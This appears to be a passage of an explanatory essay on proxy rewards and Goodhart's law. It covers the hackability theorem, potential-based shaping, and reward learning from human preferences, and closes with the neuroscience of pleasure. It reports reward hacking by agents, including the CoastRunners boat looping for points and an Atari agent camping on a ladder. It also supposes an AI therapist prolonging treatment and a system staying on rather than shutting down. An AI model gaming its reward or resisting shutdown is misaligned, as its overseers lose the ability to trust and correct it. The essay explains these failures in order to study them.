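The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It then scores cleaning only the attic (1 point) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points), although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Because the proxy and the owner's values rank these choices in opposite orders, the pair is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot has to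 either clean a room or leave it. The proxy still scores some choices differently when the owner values them equally, and scores others equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference between two choices.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random, because it can then give a higher reward to a worse policy. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise does nothing. On average, it gets 0.1 from the proxy and is worth 0.1 to the owner. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, which gets 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

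Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They proved that, when the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The first kind of proxy is equivalent to the true reward, and the second is useless. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, for rewards that depend only on the current step.

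This happens because total reward is a weighted sum. To calculate it, we multiply how often a policy takes each action in each state by the reward for that action, then add up the results. If we picture policies as points on a map, each reward function is a flat, tilted surface above it. When two surfaces tilt in different directions, some direction on the map always leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. An agent that can change its policy slightly in any direction can therefore raise one reward while lowering the other.

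The theorem still applies if the agent can choose only from good policies, meaning those within some small distance of the best score on the proxy, because these policies can still vary in every direction. It also applies to policies that are nearly free of randomness. But it doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight ways of cleaning or not cleaning three rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without contradicting it. The gaps between the policies on the list make this simpler reward possible.

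The theorem doesn't show that a hackable proxy will do any damage. Suppose the proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 and the other two rooms at 1. This pair is hackable because cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 99.5%, earns slightly more from the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth 0.005 less to the owner. Yet a robot that maximised the proxy would clean all three rooms, as the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts disagreements about policies that an agent may never come across, and it treats tiny losses the same as large ones.

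### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Whether a disagreement does damage depends on the path an agent takes as it improves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes policies by the same frequencies, with later steps counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction where that reward increases fastest, and the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two disagree.

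A learning agent can be compared to a walker in a field who is told to go north, when what matters is how far he gets in a direction 60° east of north. In the open field, every 100 metres he walks north takes him 50 metres in the direction that matters. Then he reaches a fence that runs north-west, and he follows it because he can still get further north that way. Every 100 metres along the fence takes him 71 metres further north but moves him back 26 metres in the direction that matters.

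The fence represents one of the flat faces, which limit what any policy can do. If the angle between the two arrows is less than 90° and the agent starts away from the faces, following the proxy always raises the true reward at first. Once the agent reaches a face, it has to change direction, and the true reward may then start to fall, depending on the angles. If the right direction had been only 30° east of north, the walker would have gained 26 metres for every 100 walked along the same fence instead of losing 26.

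The danger grows with optimisation pressure, which is how hard the agent searches for behaviour that scores highly. The agent first makes the changes that raise the proxy fastest, so later changes of the same size raise it less. Eventually its changes barely raise the proxy, but they can still greatly reduce the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used four kinds of small simulated environment, including grids, cliffs with a risk of falling, and networks of up to 512 states with random connections. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that were more or less similar to it. They then increased the optimisation pressure from almost random behaviour to nearly the best possible score on the proxy. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases,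 the true reward reached a peak and then fell.

The fall tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, as expected from the geometry, though the correlation was only 0.29. It was slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the distant future. The number of states made no clear difference. We can infer little about practical systems from the 19.3% figure, because nobody designed these rewards for a purpose, and a different mix of proxies would have given a different figure.

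### When to stop

The geometry also suggests a way to avoid the fall. The designer may not know the true reward, but may be confident that the angle between it and the proxy is no more than some limit, θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that training can stop safely at the first point where:

(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepness of the proxy)

The change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new sets of frequencies, and the steepness is the gain per unit of distance when no face is in the way. For the walker, the steepness is 1 and the gain along the fence is 0.71 per metre. If the right direction could be as much as 60° off, the threshold is 0.87. The gain is below that, so he should stop at the fence. If the direction could be at most 30° off, the threshold is 0.5, and he can keep going. No true reward within the limit can have fallen before the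 stopping point, but continuing past it would lower at least one.

In their experiments the rule prevented every fall, but at a high price. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the random networks, where half of the cases lost almost nothing, and largest in the cliff environments. The rule is expensive because it protects against the worst true reward within the limit, even when the actual one would have kept rising. It also depends on θ. If the real angle is wider than the designer believed, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule. (Another approach, which keeps the agent close to a trusted reference policy, also limits how far it can go.)

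### Does this matter for mild optimisation?

One could object that all of this concerns the worst case. Skalse and colleagues proved that a bad step exists, not that any agent will take it, and most practical uses of a proxy don't push it near its limit. This objection has considerable support. The forager gained from sweetness until it had compared nine foods, and the true reward never fell in about four out of five of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues ran.

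Even strong selection can be harmless if the errors are well behaved. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a score, M, that is the sum of a goal, G, and an error, both following bell curves centred on zero. If G varies more than the error, and only cases with a score above m are kept, then for large m:

𝔼 [G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If a is 3, b is 1 and c is 0, the expected goal is about three quarters of the threshold, however high the threshold is. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but the expected goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

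The result changes when very large errors are more common than very large goal values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on how often extreme errors occur. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal averages 1 and exceeds 20 about twice in a billion cases. Under one choice of settings, the error exceeds 20 once in 400 cases, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. A score above 20 is then almost always due to error. Among cases scoring above a threshold m, the expected goal is about 1/m², or 0.01 when the threshold is 10. They chose this example to show that such a collapse is possible, and the formula applies only to very high thresholds, so the example supports the objection as much as it answers it.

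A harder problem is knowing what counts as mild. If one food in N is the odd one, and everything else stays the same, the forager does best by comparing about √(N + 1) − 1 foods. That is 2 foods when N is 10, 9 when N is 100, and about 31 when N is 1,000. Comparing nine foods would be far too many in the first case, right in the second, and too few in the third. A forager that has eaten only ordinary foods cannot tell which case it is in.

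The objection also works only for some of the causes. Holding back helps when the proxy fails at the extremes, because the proxy and the outcome then rise together up to a point. In the heart trial, doctors gave ordinary patients a drug that changed the heartbeat as intended, and more of those patients died. The doctors had not searched through thousands of treatments for the one that gave the smoothest recording. When the outcome falls as the proxy rises, the angle between the two arrows is more than 90°, and even a small step in the proxy's direction makes the outcome worse.

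## What happens when progress is rewarded as if it were the goal?

Shaping rewards, the extra payments for progress that designers add to speed up learning, can become a goal in themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used them to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of the first attempts. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have it circling the goal instead.)

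If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres and the goal is outside the circle, each lap takes it 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. The agent earned reward for moving closer and lost none for moving away, so it could keep earning reward without ever reaching the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

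DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward. They had that effect, but they were the game's own score, and OpenAI had not added them to speed up learning. A designer who uses an existing score can therefore reward progress without deciding to. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Charging for the way back

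Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer gives every state a number, P, called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. On each step the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward:

g·P(s′) − P(s)

As before, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and g is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward by multiplying it once for each step of delay.

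Klassen illustrates the difference with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each step between positions has a reward of −1, the final step to the goal has a reward of 100, and g is 1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step between positions that goes towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. An agent that goes straight from the far end to the goal earns 106, while one that goes back and forth 107 times earns 107 without reaching the goal.

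Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back carries a penalty of 3. Going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

The same thing happens on any route. With g equal to 1, the shaping rewards for a route through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ add up to:

[P(s₁) − P(s₀)] + [P(s₂) − P(s₁)] + … + [P(sₙ) − P(sₙ₋₁)] = P(sₙ) − P(s₀)

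Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. On a closed loop, those two belong to the same state, so the sum is zero.

With g below 1, the terms cancel in the same way and leave gⁿ·P(sₙ) − P(s₀). A loop can then earn a little. If g is 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10, an agent that stands still there gets 0.9 × (−10) + 10, or 1, on the first step. This gives it no advantage, because gⁿ·P(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the steps go by, leaving −P(s₀) whatever the agent does. Standing still forever brings in 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and every other policy that starts in the same state also collects 10 from shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single steps may give a positive reward, but no policy can raise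 its total by looping.

Shaping of this kind changes every policy's total reward from a given start by the same amount, so the policies keep their order even if the potential is a terrible guide to the task. The shaped reward is therefore unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

The guarantee has conditions. If the agent runs forever with g below 1, the potentials must stay within fixed limits. If g is 1, the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks that end after a finite time, every end state must also have a potential of zero. For example, suppose a maze has an exit that gives a reward of 1 and a pit that gives none, and the designer assigns the pit a potential of 5 because it is close to the exit. With g equal to 1, an agent that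 starts at a potential of zero and falls into the pit collects 5 in shaping rewards. The task then ends, so no later step cancels those rewards, and the agent earns more by falling into the pit than the 1 it would get by reaching the exit.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward for moving between states does not have this form, there is some environment where it makes a worse policy look best. A bonus without this form can still be harmless in some environments, as the bicycle's would be on a one-way street. But a designer has to know something about the environment to use such a bonus safely, while the formula works without that knowledge.

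### A hint that wears off

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find it quickly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on the choice of potential. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because the agent then has almost nothing left to learn. In practice, designers usually don't know these values, so they estimate them. For a grid where attempted moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

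*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for several common methods that estimate the value of each action, an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates include the potentials. Shaping has even less effect on policy-gradient methods. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that potential-based shaping leaves their average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

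So the safe kind of shaping may help less than an agent needs, and researchers have looked for ways around the restriction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one group found a method for turning any extra reward into a potential-based one, but another group later showed that the conversion could change the best policy. Gupta and colleagues use a second learning process to adjust how much an extra reward counts. This process evaluates each setting by how well the resulting agent does on the original reward, and it can turn off a harmful extra reward completely.

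### Three states

Potential-based shaping rewards a change in how promising the agent's position is. Designers can easily reward the position itself instead, which gives the agent the reward again for every step it stays there. The experts Booth and colleagues studied often did this when they rated how good each situation was.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy built a very small environment to find out how much damage this can do. It has three states:

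1. The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability, e, at each step.
2. The middle state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
3. The goal has a reward of M, a large number. After one step there, the agent goes back to the common state.

The middle state is unpleasant in itself but has a high value because the goal is one step away. The agent's task is to get the highest average reward per step over an endless run.

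With M = 20 and e = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better.

Suppose the designer's proxy gives the correct reward for the common state and the goal but gives the middle state a reward of x instead of −1. An agent that keeps moving collects x + 20 every 102 steps, while an agent that stays in the middle collects 102x in the same time. Staying yields more reward when x is greater than 20/101, or about 0.20.

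| Proxy reward for the middle state | Proxy average if the agent keeps moving | Proxy average if it stays in the middle | True average of the policy that scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1 | −1 |

An error of 1.1 does no harm, but a slightly larger one produces the worst average any policy can get. The proxy in the third row still rewards the goal 80 times as much as the middle state. If we draw the true reward and this proxy as arrows, as in the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, the angle between them is only about 3°.

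Marklund and colleagues call the mistake conflation and define it as mixing some value into the reward:

proxy = (1 − b)·reward + b·value

The degree of conflation, b, lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. In the example, the middle state is worth about 18.6 more than the common state because the agent skips the long wait. With 6% of value mixed in, the agent still follows the best policy, but with 7% it stays in the middle state. The main theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst average if M is large enough and e is small enough. The tipping point is roughly b = e + 1/M, so when M = 1,000 and e = 0.001, a conflation of about 0.2% is enough.

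They trace the sensitivity to two features of the environment:

- Some states offer a high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can return to them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing the example shows why both matter. If the agent could leave the common state at once, it would reach the goal every third step, and x would have to exceed 10 before staying in the middle earned more reward. If the agent could not stay in the middle, too large a reward for passing through would not change its behaviour.

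### Why people's choices reward the means

Human feedback, which OpenAI hoped might correct the boat's behavior, can introduce the same mistake because people consider future outcomes when they choose. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant can't tell from her choice whether she likes the taste or is thinking of her health.

Common methods of learning rewards from choices assume that people compare clips of behaviour by adding up the reward in each one. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where the clip ends. People will then usually prefer a clip that ends in the middle state to one that ends in the common state, because it ends closer to the goal. These methods ignore what comes after the clip, so they can explain the preference only by giving the middle state a high reward.

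They proved that the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant, if the data is unlimited, the clips each show a single move from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together. In the example with M = 20, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, about 18.6 for the middle state and 19.8 for the goal. An agent trained on them would stay in the middle, and with e = 0.01 it would do so for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value from them.

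The result assumes that people look ahead in this particular way, but it doesn't require them to make errors in judgement. Even if Alice is right that vegetables are good for her, the assistant will learn the wrong thing.

### The top of the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agents started by learning from a human player's demonstrations, and their reward came from a model trained on a judge's comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long.

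Marklund and colleagues see their three states in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a ladder to reach a key, and one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top is easy to repeat, whereas finishing the level, they say, ends the game and any further reward. In Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect hid, and rarely jumped up to catch him.

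The behaviour fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence about its cause. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that compared clips by the game's real score and didn't look ahead. The human judges were contractors told to consider only what they could see in the clip. The ladder could also have acquired a reward in another way. The reward model is trained only on which clip won, so if a winning clip shows the agent on the ladder and then scoring, the model may assign reward to the ladder as well as the score. Both explanations end with a means being rewarded, but only the theory's depends on human foresight.

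Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model and stopped collecting feedback. With new comparisons, a judge could have preferred clips of more useful behavior to clips of the agent standing on a ladder.

Marklund and colleagues also offer two hypothetical cases outside games. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably give some credit for these short abstentions. Because the rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, the system might earn the most reward by arranging short abstentions indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a company would notice and fix this, but the system might then do the same with some other intermediate step.

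The second case is a system whose designers want it to shut down. If it earns some reward for each step towards shutting down, it could have a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown usually argue that staying on is useful for almost any goal. Here, the reason to stay on would come from a reward meant to make the system shut down.

Neither case has the form that the theorems require. The definition of conflation requires the proxy to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be too strict for real settings, where anticipation will influence a learned reward in messier ways. Their main theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem about environments with the two features, and experiments in real ones, to future work. The example does show that rewarding valued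 steps will not always lead an agent to finish a task as a person would. It is still unknown how often real tasks are this sensitive.

### Rating decisions instead of places

People's foresight can also do much less damage, depending on what the learned reward describes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Suppose every step of a journey earns a reward of −1, and two clips each show two steps. Both clips total −2, but in the first the traveller takes the shortest route and in the second he walks away from his destination. Most viewers would prefer the first clip, while a judge who only added up the rewards would rate the two equally.

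On this account, a method meant to learn rewards from people's choices instead learns the optimal advantage of each action. This is the change in total reward if the agent takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards, rather than following the best policy from the start. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one.

Treating advantages as rewards is a mistake, but it does no harm if they are exact. The highest possible total is 0, and an agent can get it only by taking a best action every time. In the three-state example with M = 20, staying in the middle has an advantage of about −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. Using the advantage as a reward is the same as potential-based shaping with the true values as the potential, which Ng and colleagues singled out as the ideal case. A high value for the middle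 state becomes a reward for arriving there and a penalty for leaving, so the agent can't collect that reward again by staying.

Learned advantages contain errors, however, and these can add up around a loop. Suppose each step around a four-step loop should score 0 or less, but the network gives it 0.01. The agent gains 0.04 per lap and can keep circling, like the bicycle. Knox and colleagues show that treating the learned numbers as rewards can cause this kind of problem only if the highest score in some state differs from 0. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues also found in experiments that agents did poorly when maximising an approximate advantage as if it were a reward.

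Knox and colleagues recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each state, without adding up the scores. They argue that chatbot developers were already doing something close to this by accident. The usual training method treats each reply in a conversation as a separate task, which amounts to setting g to 0. That is hard to justify if the reward model's scores are rewards, since later turns surely matter, but easier to justify if the scores are advantages, which already take later turns into account.

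## Is pleasure an evolved proxy for biological success?

An animal can't learn from the number of descendants it will leave. If evolution gave it a proxy reward to learn from instead, pleasure is the obvious candidate. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer defined pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep, and pain as one that it tries to get rid of. He argued that a creature that took pleasure in harmful acts would keep doing them, and one that found beneficial acts painful would avoid them, so both would soon die out. He concluded that the surviving species must be those in which, on average, pleasure went with acts that keep a creature alive.

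The words "on average" allow for misleading cases, since selection can favour a signal that does harm in a few environments. The argument also depends on Spencer's definition of pleasure as whatever a creature tries to keep, which means that pleasure automatically affects behaviour. If pleasure is instead a way that an experience feels, someone still has to show that the feeling changes what the creature does.

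William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that natural selection can match pleasure to benefit only if feelings affect behaviour. A breed of animals that enjoyed suffocating would die out, but only if the enjoyment led them to hold their heads under water. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, burns could be delightful and breathing could be agony, and selection could not correct this. James took the actual match between feelings and benefits as evidence that feelings do affect behaviour. He admitted many exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that are either not vital or not universal. So the argument is strong for suffocation and starvation, but much weaker for pleasures that few of our ancestors had.

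### The same warmth, pleasant or unpleasant

Food and heat are useful only up to a point, so if they always gave the same amount of pleasure, pleasure would be a poor guide to their usefulness. In 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac published experiments with people who could describe what they felt. His later review, *Sensory pleasure* (Cabanac, 1979), reports that people find a warm stimulus pleasant when their bodies are too cold and a cold one pleasant when they are too hot. He calls this dependence of pleasure on the body's state alliesthesia.

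*Hedonic Hotspots*, by Smith, Mahler and colleagues, describes the same pattern with tastes. Rats respond more positively to sweetness when they are hungry than when they are full. A solution saltier than seawater normally repels them, but after experimenters deplete their sodium, the rats respond to it as if it were sugar.

These results rule out the idea that pleasure simply measures the strength of a taste or the temperature of the skin. Cabanac goes further and concludes that pleasure is always a sign of a useful stimulus. Saccharin is a counterexample if "useful" means nourishing. He adds that the brain judges usefulness against a set point, the level at which it tries to hold a quantity such as body temperature, and the set point can move. At the start of a fever, people feel cold and want blankets at a temperature where they would normally throw them off. So pleasure follows the body's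 attempts to regulate itself, and good regulation usually, but not always, helps an animal survive.

*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) describes a theory by Keramati and Gutkin that would produce alliesthesia. They propose that the brain rewards any movement towards a set point and penalises any movement away from it. Suppose the set point is 37°C, the reward equals the reduction in distance from it, and a hot bath warms the body by half a degree. Someone at 36°C gets a reward of 0.5 from the bath, and someone at 38°C gets −0.5. An animal also can't increase its total reward by chilling itself and then warming up, because the penalty for cooling cancels the reward for warming.

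This is the arithmetic of potential-based shaping, in which the rewards around a closed loop cancel. Dayan suggests, more speculatively, that animals may receive no external reward. Evolution may instead have given them an internal estimate of something like their expected lifetime, and any rise in that estimate would be a reward.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish between enjoying a food and being drawn to it, though ordinary speech uses one word for both. "Liking" is the immediate hedonic response to something good, and "wanting" is that thing's power to motivate behaviour. They put the terms in quotation marks to show that neither refers to what people say about their own feelings.

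Researchers measure "liking" mainly from facial reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water on their first day of life, and they gape at bitter quinine. Rats make similar tongue movements and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape, shake their heads and wipe their mouths when they taste quinine. Researchers count the positive movements to score "liking". They measure "wanting" by how much an animal eats, how long it spends eating, or how hard it will work for the food.

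Smith and colleagues used both measures to find out what an opioid drug does in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the front of the brain. They injected tiny droplets of the drug at different points, then stained the tissue for a protein that active neurons produce, which showed how far each droplet had acted.

| Where the drug acted | "Liking" movements for sugar | Eating |
|---|---|---|
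| One spot of about a cubic millimetre | Up to four times the usual number | Increased |
| A smaller spot further back | Fewer than usual | Increased |
| Other parts tested | No increase | Increased |

In the middle row, the rats ate more but showed fewer signs of enjoying the sugar. Smith and colleagues point out that an injection is an unnatural stimulus, so the results show that one response can increase without the other, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

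The split matters for the older idea that the brain has a single pleasure centre. In 1954 Olds and Milner found that rats with an electrode in a certain part of the brain would stimulate themselves repeatedly, and would starve if nobody stopped them. Many researchers concluded that the dopamine pathways involved were a pleasure circuit. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, objects that activity in these pathways rises before an animal reaches its goal and drops just before it gets there, when opioid-sensitive pathways take over. On that evidence, the rats may have intensely "wanted" the stimulation without enjoying it much.

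### Taste as a first guess

If "liking" and "wanting" can separate, why have both? Dayan's answer starts from the delay between eating and digestion. What finally counts is nourishment, but the gut takes a long time to detect it, and a late reward is hard to learn from. Taste is available at once and is usually a good guess. Dayan proposes that "liking" works as a potential, P, in the sense used for shaping rewards, while the signal from the gut supplies the actual reward, r. The animal's prediction error is then:

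r + [P(s′) − P(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

A sweet taste raises P immediately, which gives the animal a positive prediction error long before any nutrients arrive. P stays high during digestion and then returns to zero. If the food was as nourishing as it tasted, r arrives at that moment and exactly offsets the drop.

Using a learning rate of 0.4, Dayan simulated three foods. One has a nutrition of 2 and no sweetness, another has a sweetness of 2 and no nutrition, and the last has 1 of each. Suppose for simplicity that the gut's signal comes one step after the taste. On the first meal of the sweet food with no nutrition, the taste gives a prediction error of 2, so the value of choosing that food rises to 0.8. Then P falls from 2 to 0 with no nutrients to make up for it, and the animal gets a prediction error of −2. From the next meal on, the animal partly expects this disappointment as soon as it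 tastes the food, which lowers the value of choosing it.

| Meals eaten | Sweet and empty | Moderately sweet and nutritious | Nutritious but not sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The empty food is the most attractive of the three after each of the first three meals, but the other two have overtaken it by the fourth. Each extra step between taste and digestion would delay the correction and keep the empty food attractive for longer. The animal's initial guess about the moderately sweet food is good, so it has nothing to unlearn and the value it assigns rises steadily towards the right figure.

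The timing of the guess matters as well as its size. In another of Dayan's simulations, the effect of the taste fades gradually before the gut has finished processing the food. The animal learns quickly at first, but then values the food less for a while because it experiences the fading as a series of small disappointments. Its estimate of the food's value recovers later.

On this account, sweetness is only a potential, so saccharin misleads an animal only for a time. Experience removes saccharin's pull completely, although P stays at 2 and the animal may go on "liking" a taste that it no longer "wants". If sweetness were itself the reward, r, no amount of experience would reduce the pull. Deciding between these views requires evidence from real animals, and Dayan knew of no experiment with his three foods.

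### Separating the mouth from the stomach

Other experiments have come close by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one straight into its stomach. Researchers can pair one neutral flavour with sugar in the stomach and another with plain water, then see which flavour the animal comes to prefer. Dayan reads a large body of such work as showing that the senses of the mouth and nose drive "liking", while slower signals from the gut drive how much the animal goes on to consume. The gut signals travel to the brain mainly along the vagus nerve and reach the dopamine system.

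In one study, sucralose, a sweetener without calories, caused as much dopamine release as sugar in the lower part of the striatum, a region involved in learning and motivation, but not in the upper part. Dayan takes the equal release as support for his model, in which a sweet taste produces a prediction error whatever the food contains. However, the same result would be expected if sweetness were a reward in its own right. The evidence against that alternative is that calories in the gut affect how much animals consume and how hard they work, whatever they taste. Researchers also disagree about which nerve pathway carries the effect of nutrients. One group traced it through the right side of the vagus nerve to the upper striatum, and another through the left side to the dopamine neurons that supply the lower part.

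The gut's signal is also a proxy. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, and the liver readily turns it into fat, which would have been useful to an animal facing a lean season. But fructose apparently produces little "wanting" after it is swallowed, so an animal guided only by the gut's signal would undervalue fructose.

Correction also depends on the animal knowing which food caused which result. When researchers gave animals nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often credited the wrong one. A similar mistake can change "liking" itself. Animals that fall ill after eating a food come to find its taste unpleasant, even if the food didn't cause the illness, and if they then avoid it, they will never discover the error.

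Dayan argues that the gut's response to food matters more than taste in overeating, and that the evidence doesn't support the common explanation that people overeat because manufacturers have made food too delicious. If he is right, the signal that leads people to overeat comes from the gut, and this signal is supposed to correct the one from taste.

### Why pleasure might track comparisons

Even if pleasure responded perfectly to the body's needs, that would not explain why people who become richer or get a better job often feel much as they did before. If pleasure measured success, it should stay high after their circumstances improve.

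In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an explanation for why happiness would depend on expectations. They assumed that happiness has a lowest and a highest level and that people can't notice very small differences in it. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the smallest difference a farmer can feel is 1 point. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 kilos, he can't feel the difference between a method that yields 500 kilos and one that yields 505, because it is worth only half a point. If he expects about 500 kilos and the scale covers only 450 to 550, the same difference is worth 5 points, and he picks the better method. A scale that moves with his expectations therefore helps him choose well. The drawback is that a farmer who expects 900 kilos and gets them is no happier than one who expects 500 and gets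 500. Neighbours' harvests can also move the scale, because they show what was achievable that year.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, came at the question through learning. They borrowed the search for an optimal reward that Singh and colleagues had introduced, and gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − L)

Here r is the food the agent gets, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and L is a fixed aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much the agent cares about food itself, about doing better than it expected, and about reaching its aspiration. The researchers tried many combinations in a small grid with walls, food and a few hazards, and scored the agents only by the food they found. These are the averages for the best agents of each kind:

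| Environment | Food only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Finding food moves the agent somewhere else | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helps because it makes empty squares unpleasant. With an aspiration of 0.95, an agent gets −0.95 on each empty square, so it soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. An agent rewarded only for food gets zero everywhere until it finds some, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones.

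When the food moves, the agent rewarded only for food stays on the empty square for a long time, while the agent with an aspiration of 0.95 leaves sooner. After long experience, the first agent values the food square at 100 and the second values it at 5. Once the food is gone, each further step there produces a prediction error of about −1 for both agents, which is a large correction to a value of 5 but a tiny one to a value of 100.

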